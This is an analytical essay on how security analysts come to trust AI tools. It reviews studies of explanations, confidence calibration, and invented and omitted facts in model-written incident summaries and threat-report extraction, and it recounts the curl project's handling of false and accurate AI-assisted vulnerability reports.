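In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees worked in all three tiers and had one to seven years' experience. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, so well-connected analysts may be overrepresented.

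Most interviewees cared little about which features had influenced a model. They wanted the important indicators and next steps during triage, and context from their own organisation. One said that a confidence percentage would mean more with "some context about how that percentage was generated".

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed login. A conventional explanation highlights the words in the log that most affected the score, such as "invalid user" and "admin". They propose telling the analyst instead that the same address had tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" is not a valid account on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign. An analyst can check each of those statements against other records, whereas the highlighted words only repeat the log.

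Most worryingly, participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One interviewee thought that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. Analysts may learn this way from false alarms, but not from missed attacks that nobody discovers.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust–explainability curve", in which trust rises as explanations become moderately detailed and falls when they become too detailed. To draw it, they coded interview statements by level of trust and amount of detail, then averaged the trust scores. For example, they coded an analyst's statement that they would trust a quick summary as high trust at moderate detail. The curve therefore peaks at the amount of detail at which analysts say they would trust a tool most, and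 it could peak at the same point for a tool that is often wrong.

Their paper briefly describes a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or layered ones suited to their role. With the layered explanations, average triage time fell from 4.1 minutes to 3.3, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. The paper does not say how many people took part or how the researchers measured the match. More importantly, matching the model's confidence is good only if that confidence is calibrated, because an analyst who fully trusts a model that is confident but wrong also matches its confidence.

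Explanations also take time to judge. In 32 interviews described in the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, security professionals reported fewer alerts but more work interpreting reasons, scores and evidence trails. Singh and Mulgund's *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* describes how analysts' attention moves from the signal to the explanation, and how their decisions to override the tool depend partly on whether they expect scrutiny. Analysts may therefore follow a verdict because its written reasons will be easy to defend later, rather than because they believe it.

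### How trust may settle during a session

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examined behaviour as well as opinions. Participants triaged a series of alerts in a simulated SOC, with an AI that recommended priorities and gave short explanations. Some alerts were clearly harmless or malicious, while others were borderline or deliberately misleading. The researchers logged each decision, how long it took and whether it departed from the recommendation, and occasionally asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud. Each person took part in one session, and not all were professional analysts.

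Some participants accepted more recommendations as the session went on and spent less time on each. Others became sceptical after the AI made early mistakes, and kept checking and overriding it even when it improved. A few switched between the two approaches depending on how serious or ambiguous an alert seemed. Malamas and Koutras conclude that early experiences can give people a lasting tendency to rely on the AI or resist it.

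Participants also accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, much as non-experts did when talking to a model. People who already distrusted the AI took cautious wording as confirmation that their distrust was right. Frequent high-confidence recommendations seemed to move participants towards automatic acceptance more quickly.

These are useful hypotheses, but Malamas and Koutras report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. Their comparison of early experiences is also hard to interpret, because they write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who saw misleading recommendations early with people who did not. Perhaps they mean people who noticed the early mistakes. If so, the sceptics may have been more careful from the start, and the mistakes may not have changed them.

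### Matching confidence to the cost of a mistake

An analyst needs more than a calibrated probability to decide what to do with an alert. A verdict of "harmless" with 95% confidence still leaves a 5% chance of an attack, which may be too high to close the alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes displays that take into account how serious each kind of mistake would be.

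Let *p* be the calibrated probability that an alert is an attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when:

*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9.1%, that it is malicious. The benign verdict with 95% confidence implies a 5% chance, so the analyst could safely close that alert. If a miss were more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall below 5% and the analyst should escalate it.

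The threshold works only if the scores are well calibrated. At a cost ratio of ten to one, an analyst should close the alert that scored 80% in the test set but had a true probability of 7.5% in a SOC with few attacks. An analyst who saw the uncorrected score would escalate it.

The proposed display shows the calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is and a recommendation based on the threshold. As a precaution, the system recommends escalating any alert with high uncertainty, even if its probability is below the threshold. But Chowdhury and Tanvir define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, which is above a threshold of 9.1%, so the precaution never changes a recommendation. An alert at 9%, where escalating and closing have almost the same expected loss, is labeled "low uncertainty". The label would be more useful if the high-uncertainty range surrounded the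 threshold.

They tested the idea on recorded network traffic with two conventional machine-learning models, a logistic regression and a random forest. No people took part. Fixed rules stood in for analysts:

- With only a label, the simulated analyst escalated alerts that the model scored at 50% or more.
- With uncalibrated confidence, the simulated analyst required 70%.
- With the proposed display, the simulated analyst followed the 9.1% threshold.

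| Model | Display | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Uncalibrated confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Uncalibrated confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
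| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Most of the very large fall in missed attacks probably comes from lowering the threshold from 50% to 9.1%, because escalating many more alerts means missing fewer attacks. The simulation also weighted errors by the same ten-to-one ratio that set the threshold. It did not test the lower threshold on uncalibrated scores, so we can't tell how much calibration contributed.

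Chowdhury and Tanvir interpret the results as evidence that uncalibrated confidence misleads analysts, but the simulation assumed this by making the analyst demand 70% instead of 50%. Even so, the random forest's total cost was slightly lower with uncalibrated confidence than with only a label.

Real analysts might not follow a recommendation to escalate an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless, especially with hundreds more waiting. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment to find out, with 25 people from a university and 15 practitioners. It would count missed attacks and false alarms separately. They explain that they have left the experiment for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval, although parts of their description are in the past tense. Participants would judge the same alerts with all three displays, so they might recognise some alerts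 despite the shuffled order.

### Which signals help people reject wrong advice

Several recent experiments outside security operations recorded how people responded to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes the same pattern in an earlier study by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations helped people accept right recommendations but not reject wrong ones.

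Some explanations made people less selective about when to follow the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people new to AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong. The explanations persuaded these readers but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI, but a substantial part of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

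Explanations can also raise people's confidence in themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate in the experiment, participants would have done much better by always following it, so explanations did not fix under-reliance either.

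Bad reasoning may be a poor guide to whether a model's verdict is wrong. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of language models' correct verdicts on code vulnerabilities rested on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and its reasoning is bad in all 20 of the others. At the study's rate, about 24 of its correct verdicts would also have bad reasoning. An analyst who rejected every verdict with bad reasoning would discard about 24 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. She would still be right to question the reasoning, because a team that acts on a false explanation may fix the wrong code.

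Sources have done better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though the paper cautions that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. It also reports that inconsistencies within an explanation can make people doubt an answer. In a SOC, the equivalent of a source would be a link that an analyst can open to check the log entry or query behind each claim.

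Showing arguments against the tool's own answer is also promising. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. Reasoning traces and one-sided explanations led people to believe more answers, while showing reasons both for and against an answer gave the lowest rate of false trust. If each group saw the same share of wrong answers, the lower rate means that people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. General suspicion would not explain this result, because if 30% of the answers are wrong and people reject some at random, about 30% of those they accept will still be wrong.

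*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which users over-relied on an AI less when they saw reasons it might be wrong than when they saw ordinary supporting explanations. It proposes showing such reasons only when the user's trust is high, because they may lead someone who already doubts the tool to reject good advice. A SOC tool that did this would have to estimate each analyst's trust during a shift.

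Some larger studies did not address wrong advice directly. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) tested explanations in phishing warnings on 750 people and found that those written by a language model could protect people at least as well as those written by hand. It measured how often people clicked through the warnings, which shows whether they heed a warning but not whether they can recognise a mistaken one. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people reasoning problems and found that they performed about as well with a summary of the model's reasoning as with the answer alone.

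| Signal | Evidence | Did people reject wrong advice better? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Experiment with right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Reasons for and against | Experiment with right and wrong answers | Yes, judging by the lower rate of false trust |
| Ordinary explanations | Several experiments with right and wrong advice | Usually not, and sometimes worse |
| Hybrid and counterfactual displays | Rajhans's experiment with analysts and students | Unknown, because the results combine right and wrong advice |
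| Layered explanations for each role | Interviews, a survey and a small pilot | Unknown, because the evidence is mostly about attitudes |
| Confidence matched to costs | Simulation without people | Not tested |

The two signals with the best results have not had a comparable test on working SOC analysts. Bono's method of planting errors would suit such a test. Half the analysts could see only the agent's reasons for its verdict, while the other half also see its best argument for the opposite verdict and links to the evidence. If the additions work, the second group should miss fewer planted attacks without raising many more false alarms.

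## Invented and missing facts in incident summaries and threat reports

A link to a log entry helps an analyst check a model's statement, but not find an event the model left out. This matters most for incident summaries and threat reports, because colleagues act on a page of text and may never open the thousands of records behind it. Models already do a lot of this writing. Among eSentire's analysts, writing and editing text was the second most common use of GPT-4.

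### Inventions, omissions and missing context

Factual mistakes in a summary have different causes, and an analyst has to look in different places to catch them. People often call any factual mistake by a language model a hallucination. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026), for example, uses the word for invented vulnerability identifiers, wrong severity ratings and fictional malware behaviour.

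An invented fact has no basis in the evidence. For example, a model might attribute a break-in to a software flaw and cite a CVE number (an identifier in a public catalogue of known flaws) that does not exist or belongs to an unrelated product. To catch this, the analyst has to look up the number and check whether the affected server runs the software listed in the entry.

An omission is a relevant fact that is in the evidence but missing from the summary, such as a second account the attacker used. Rereading the summary won't reveal it, so the analyst has to go back to the logs and list the accounts herself.

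A model can also reason soundly from the evidence and still be wrong because it lacks local context. Suppose one account opens remote sessions on 40 machines at two in the morning. It is reasonable to suspect an intruder unless you know that the IT department installs updates this way every month. The logs may look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to check the maintenance calendar or ask the administrator. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a university SOC where triage depended on this kind of knowledge about the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts.

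The distinction between invented and missing facts matters when a team tries to fix the problem, because a better model may invent less, but no model can work out what is in a maintenance calendar it has never seen. The categories can also overlap. If a model replaces the compromised account's name with another, it has invented one fact and omitted another.

### Summaries of 50 real incidents

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, ran controlled experiments with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Writing with the model could reduce analysts' effort and make summaries more readable and consistent.

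*DeepFaith* (2026), which proposes incident reports tied to evidence, takes this as a reason to use language models to communicate findings rather than to reason by themselves. That division is hard to maintain in practice because choosing what goes into a summary requires judging what mattered in the incident, and omissions come from that judgement.

Joint writing probably helps because an analyst who has investigated an incident can notice that something is missing. She loses this advantage if she hasn't seen the evidence or considers only what the draft mentions. Readability and consistency are also poor guides to completeness, because a summary with every usual heading filled in looks finished whether or not it mentions the second account. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, add that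 the study tested summaries written after the event in controlled conditions.

Google (2024) had earlier claimed that generative AI let its incident responders write summaries 51% faster and improved the summaries' quality. It estimated that a thorough summary can take nearly an hour. An hour's work would take about 29 minutes if "51% faster" means 51% less time, or about 40 minutes if it means 51% more summaries per hour. Google was describing its own tool, and Kurt Thomas, one of Kramer's co-authors, also works at Google.

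### Extracting facts from threat reports

Security teams use threat intelligence reports to decide which flaws to patch first. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extract the main facts from 350 of these reports. The reports covered 86 attack groups and averaged 3,009 words.

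For each report, the model had to name the group, the start date of its campaign, the CVE numbers of the flaws it exploited and its attack vector (its way in, such as a link in a targeted phishing email). The researchers compared the answers with a manually checked dataset. These are the results without any worked examples in the prompt, with precision first and recall second:

| Fact | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
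|---|---|---|---|
| Attack group | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Exploited flaws | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

Recall measures omissions. If the reports contained 100 exploited flaws, GPT-4o would find 87 and miss 13. Its precision of 0.67 means it would list about 130 flaws, 43 of them wrong.

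Those 43 may not be inventions. Mezzi and colleagues point out that a report on one attack often mentions other groups and the methods the attackers used elsewhere. A model may take a real CVE number from a background paragraph and present it as part of this attack. An analyst who searches the report for the number will find it and may think she has confirmed the answer. She has to read the surrounding text to see the mistake.

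Precision equals recall for groups and campaigns, probably because each report has one right answer and the model always gave a single answer. A wrong answer then counts as both a false addition and a miss. Mezzi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as overlooking 28% of campaigns, but it more likely gave the wrong group or date for them, which could mislead a team more than no answer would.

The researchers argue that models look better in other studies because those studies use short texts. They list earlier work with precision between 0.83 and 0.89 on inputs averaging 18 to 106 words. Length is a plausible explanation, but the studies also used different texts and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

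Their results for worked examples and fine-tuning (further training on similar cases) are more mixed than their conclusion that both bring little improvement. Examples raised F1 on exploited flaws for all three models, including from 0.80 to 0.85 for Mistral. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered its F1 on group names from 0.89 to 0.80. A team that customises a model therefore needs to measure its performance on each kind of fact separately.

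In a second task, the models received a group's name and description but no report, much as when an analyst asks a chatbot about an attacker. They did far worse at naming exploited flaws. Mistral, the best at this, had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.17 without examples. The models named the right country for 70% to 78% of groups.

Gemini and Mistral scored only 0.02 on identifying the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed. Guessing among a few categories would score much higher, and giving Gemini examples raised its score to 0.54, so the models may have misunderstood the labels as well as lacked the knowledge.

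### Repeated answers and confidence

Mezzi and colleagues worried that an analyst who asks the same question twice might be told to patch two different flaws. They ran each prompt ten times, with settings chosen to make the output as repeatable as possible. Scores for extracting facts from reports barely changed between runs, with intervals usually no more than 0.02 wide, but the intervals were up to 0.06 wide without a report.

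The researchers consider this a lack of consistency, but the intervals don't measure consistency directly. They describe average scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets 90 of 100 flaws right on Monday and a different 90 right on Tuesday, its score is the same, but up to 20 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence that an answer is right. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral scored zero in every run at naming exploited flaws without a report, so asking either model again would not have helped an analyst check its answer.

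To find out whether confidence matched accuracy, Mezzi and colleagues used the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the pieces of text in its answers. They multiplied these to get a confidence score for each fact, then calculated the expected calibration error. This measure sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

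A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0. Without examples, GPT-4o's error was 0.13 for attack vectors, 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for exploited flaws, which means its confidence about exploited flaws was off by about 28 percentage points on average. Adding examples made its answers about those flaws more accurate but increased the calibration error to 0.35.

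Calibration error does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, although the researchers describe the models as overconfident. In at least one case, the model was clearly overconfident. Without a report, the fine-tuned GPT-4o got no exploited flaws right, so its calibration error of 0.91 must have come from being very confident in wrong answers.

Analysts usually see a model's wording rather than these probabilities. The study did not test whether phrases such as "I am certain" were any more reliable.

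### Do the error rates still hold in 2026?

Mezzi and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their percentages should not be applied to current models. More recent studies show progress but use different tasks, so it is impossible to say exactly how much the rates have fallen.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as agents on 135 alerts and on 25 incidents with 229 questions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than earlier models, especially on complex investigations, but the researchers still saw much room for improvement.

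Jajodia and colleagues also rewrote leading questions. "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" presumes that someone scanned the network, so they first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan. Analysts can also ask about evidence first, which lets the model answer that there is none. A model that has to name an attacker's address may pick an innocent one.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some malicious and some harmless. Several models were good at identifying stolen data. On the other tasks, the models often mistook harmless activity for an attack, and larger models did not always do better than smaller ones.

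When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations usually included the main events without adding false details, so invention was less of a problem in these cases than Mezzi's results might suggest. Unusual names and large amounts of activity seemed to cause the false alarms. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable suspicions that local context would have settled, but the benchmark does not distinguish them from alarms caused by poor reasoning.

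Models may also omit more in live work than in these tests, because the researchers had already selected the relevant stretch of log. Even so, one three-minute recording contained 1,782,760 lines, which preprocessing reduced to 3,189, and the model had to find a single malicious event. The condensed format improved some models' results on every task. But in general, if preprocessing removes an important event, even a perfect model will leave it out of the summary.

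*Beyond the Syntax* (2026) measured inventions more directly, in rules that models wrote for detecting network attacks. It counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the source material or referred to an unrelated flaw. This happened in 2.81% of rules, but in 12.91% when the prompt included proof-of-concept material, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. These figures include only inventions that software can easily find, so a rule with the right address and the wrong logic would not be counted.

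A detection rule for an invented address may never raise an alarm. The team then believes it is protected against an attack it cannot detect.

Models also label reports with codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this skill that lists every valid code in the prompt. A model that keeps to the list can't invent a code, but it can still choose the wrong one or miss a technique. The test also ignores subtechniques, so a good score would not show that a model can tell a phishing link from a phishing attachment.

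### One missing account

In the earlier example, an employee types her password into a fake login page. At 23:40, the attacker uses her account to sign in to a file server and copies some documents. One is a script that contains the password of a service account, which software uses to run the nightly backups. At 23:52, the attacker uses that account to sign in from the file server to the backup server.

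The next morning, an assistant drafts a summary. It correctly describes the fake page, the stolen password, the sign-in at 23:40 and the copied documents. It leaves out the service account, perhaps because that account signs in to the backup server every night and this sign-in looked routine. The sign-in was unusual only because it came from the file server.

As Habibzadeh and colleagues describe, a SOC bases its containment on what the analysis found. Here, the omission changes nearly every decision:

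| Decision | With the incomplete summary | With the service account included |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords to change | The employee's | The employee's and the service account's |
| Servers to examine | The file server | The file server and the backup server |
| Use of backups | Restore files as usual | Check first whether the attacker altered them |
| Accounts to watch | The employee's | Both |

The team changes the employee's password, ends her sessions and blocks the address the attacker used. It watches her account for a week, sees nothing suspicious and closes the incident. Her account is quiet only because the attacker has moved to the other account.

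Ten days later, someone uses the service account to delete backups. The analyst who receives that alert searches earlier incidents for the account's name but finds nothing, because the earlier summary omitted it, so she treats the deletion as a new attack.

An analyst could have caught the omission on the first morning by using the logs to list every account that signed in to or from the file server after 23:40, then asking for an explanation of each. Checking only the summary would not have revealed the omission, because every sentence in it was correct.

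### Why omissions are harder to notice

If the model had instead invented a second account, the administrator who tried to disable it would have found that it didn't exist. Some inventions are harder to catch, especially those that name a real but innocent person, but they at least give readers a statement to question.

An analyst can find invented facts in a summary by checking each statement, but to find an omission she may have to search the whole log. Because a summary is supposed to leave out almost everything, the reader can't tell whether the model excluded a missing event as irrelevant, overlooked it or never received it.

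*DeepFaith* proposes linking each statement in an incident report to its evidence, which makes invented facts easier to find. Links would not have revealed the omission in the summary of the stolen password, because every statement in it would have had a log entry to support it. A reader who checks several links and finds them all correct may conclude that the whole account is reliable, which could make the omission even harder to notice.

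A second model could look for facts missing from the summary by reading the logs independently and listing the accounts it finds. But if both models treat a nightly service account as routine, both will leave it out.

### When checking costs more than writing

An analyst who wants to rule out omissions in a model's draft summary has to read the evidence, just as she would to write the summary herself. The draft can therefore save her only writing time, minus the time she spends checking and correcting it.

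Suppose reading the evidence takes 35 minutes and writing takes 25. Each statement in a draft takes a minute to check, and corrections take another five minutes.

| Approach | Time |
|---|---|
| Write by hand | 60 minutes |
| Draft with 15 statements, reading all the evidence | 55 minutes |
| Draft with 30 statements, reading all the evidence | 70 minutes |
| Draft with 15 statements, checking only those | 20 minutes |

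Fully checking a short draft takes five minutes less than writing by hand, but fully checking a long one takes ten minutes more. The much shorter time in the last row comes from not reading the evidence, and an analyst who works that way would probably miss the service account.

In the company SOC that Hahn and colleagues studied, analysts considered whether the extra work of verification cancelled out the time a tool saved. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* likewise argues that agents defeat the purpose of automation if checking a ticket takes more effort than solving it by hand.

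An analyst who has just investigated the incident herself has already spent the 35 minutes, remembers the service account and can quickly see that the draft doesn't mention it. A draft is therefore safest with the person who did the investigation. It is much riskier with a manager or a colleague on the next shift, and riskiest when an agent has done the whole investigation and nobody has read the evidence. Inexperience adds to the risk. As Woo observes, organisations adopt AI because they lack expertise, but they need the same expertise to check its output.

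A team can save time by checking only the facts that containment depends on. An analyst could run a few standard searches for every account, machine and outside address involved, and for any change that would let the attacker back in. If these searches take ten minutes, the total time with a short draft rises from 20 minutes to 30, which is still half the time of writing by hand. The searches wouldn't find every omission, but one of them would have found the service account.

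One person may save time by using a model while someone else has to check its output. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have had to check false vulnerability reports that outsiders wrote with models.

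## False vulnerability reports sent to the curl project

The developers of curl, a free data-transfer tool, estimate that there are about 30 billion copies of it in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can send the project a report. Many senders now use a language model to look for flaws, and if the model reports one that doesn't exist and the sender believes it, someone at curl has to disprove it.

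Most of the evidence comes from Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project. He is not neutral about the reports, but curl has published most of them after closing them, including the false ones, so outsiders can check his account.

### How the team handles a report

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how curl handled vulnerability reports as of September 2025. The reporter submitted the claim on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour. Usually several members then assessed the claim, ran any test code and questioned the reporter, which took from a few hours to several days. The team dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker.

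If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and worked out a first patch. The team traced which versions had the flaw, wrote an advisory and assigned a CVE number. It published all this with the next release, then closed the report and made it public.

Reproducing a flaw means making it happen on the team's own machines. If the test code crashes curl, something is wrong, but the crash may not endanger anyone. If nothing happens, the claim is probably false, though the flaw could depend on a setting or system the team didn't try.

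### The end of the bounty

From April 2019, curl paid bug bounties to people who reported real vulnerabilities, with the amount based on the severity of the flaw. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. According to Stenberg's blog posts, including *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the programme began to decline in the second half of 2024 and got much worse in 2025, when false model-written reports, which he called "AI slop", multiplied. The quality of other reports also fell, and he suspected that models had misled their senders too.

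Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, an April 2026 article in the Swedish trade press, gives the rates at which reports arrived. Together with Stenberg's figures, they show how much changed:

| Period | Reports arriving | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | One a day | 15–16% |

At one report every 50 hours, curl would have received about 175 reports in 2025, and fewer than nine of them would have been real vulnerabilities. The confirmed share recovered a few months later, while reports were arriving twice as fast, so the main reason for the earlier drop can't be that researchers had already found the easy flaws, a possibility Stenberg raised.

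He first tried to improve reporters' behavior. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a question asking whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, citing "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The average reward had been roughly $1,150. If a model-written report had even a one in 50 chance of earning that, the sender could expect about $23 on average for perhaps a few minutes' work, without accounting for the maintainers' hours.

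The project also left HackerOne for GitHub but returned on 1 March, still without a bounty. It went back partly because it could not publish invalid reports on GitHub or label them as slop, and Stenberg wanted a public record of them.

### A crash that never happened

Stenberg analyzed one false report in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report blamed a nonexistent function in curl's code for a crash that never happened. As proof, it included a made-up session from gdb, a debugger that lets programmers inspect running software, with made-up values for the processor's registers.

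To refute such a report, a maintainer would first search the source code for the function. That takes seconds, but finding nothing doesn't prove the report false, because the sender might have misspelled the name, used an old version, or meant a function in one of the libraries that curl relies on. The maintainer would need to check those possibilities, read the code that does the job described in the report, and try to cause the crash, which might require a special build of curl or a server that sends malicious replies. If curl didn't crash, the maintainer would have to ask the sender for details, and the sender could have the model write another convincing page.

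Debugger output used to be good evidence that someone had run the program, because faking it well took skill, but a model can now fake it in seconds.

Other false claims are harder to refute because the code they describe exists. The summary of another talk, Stenberg's *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, mentions alarms about strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it will fit. Using strcpy is dangerous only if the text can be too long, so the maintainer has to trace where the text comes from and whether earlier code has limited its length.

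A report can also describe the code correctly but be wrong about what curl should do. In May 2026, Stenberg received a scan of curl by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, says the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, so running test code could not have refuted those three.

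The most dangerous false finding came from OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg explained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the finding had the problem backwards and recommended replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one. A maintainer who trusted the recommendation would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

### Better reports and more of them

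Invented reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying this was mainly because the tools had improved. The end of the bounty is another possible cause. Reports fell sharply soon afterwards, although the move to GitHub could also explain that fall. But maintainers of many other projects saw the same improvement, which supports Stenberg's explanation.

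In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), he writes that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, and that these reports are typically accurate but far too long. But in April, 15–16% of reports described vulnerabilities and another 30% described ordinary bugs, so more than half described neither. Some of those may have been duplicates, because several people often run the same tools. At one report a day, the reports that described neither came to nearly four a week, slightly more than the total for an average week in 2025.

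People who object to AI often advise Stenberg to ignore these reports. Someone who dismissed every report unread in 2025 would have been right more than 95% of the time, but doing the same in April 2026 would have meant discarding about one real vulnerability a week. In October, the project brought a release forward because of a flaw it rated HIGH, its first at that level since 2023, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). If the report of that flaw was among the hundreds he describes, AI helped to find it.

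The load kept growing. The project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August so that its maintainers could rest (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). In late October, the project received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026.

From 26 October, the project asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public on GitHub. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly more time to exploit a flaw. Stenberg hopes outsiders will share the work. Anyone can now comment while an issue has the label "vuln:ASSESS", and *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) says the team will reconsider a decision if someone makes a convincing argument against it.

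### What the accepted reporters did differently

The curl project received correct AI-assisted reports before 2026. By the time the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to fixes, according to an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. One source is AISLE, a company whose engineers run its AI tools on other people's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits it with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found.

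Three batches of findings from 2026 compare as follows. AISLE's results come from its own press release (AISLE, 2026), and the count of four ordinary bugs is inferred from the totals there.

| Source | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| OSS-Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of OSS-Scanner's reports, 91% described real problems, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports good but thinks the tool labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. By November, the project had also raised its standard for a LOW vulnerability, so some of AISLE's findings might not have qualified if reported then.

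Even so, AISLE differed from the senders of slop in several ways. It had people who could judge its findings, and Stenberg says "a team of skilled humans" backed them up. Its employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code, whereas Stenberg complained that many bounty hunters would argue endlessly for a finding but not help to fix it. AISLE kept returning, so it had a reputation to protect with the maintainers. OSS-Scanner's 45 findings, by contrast, came in an automated email.

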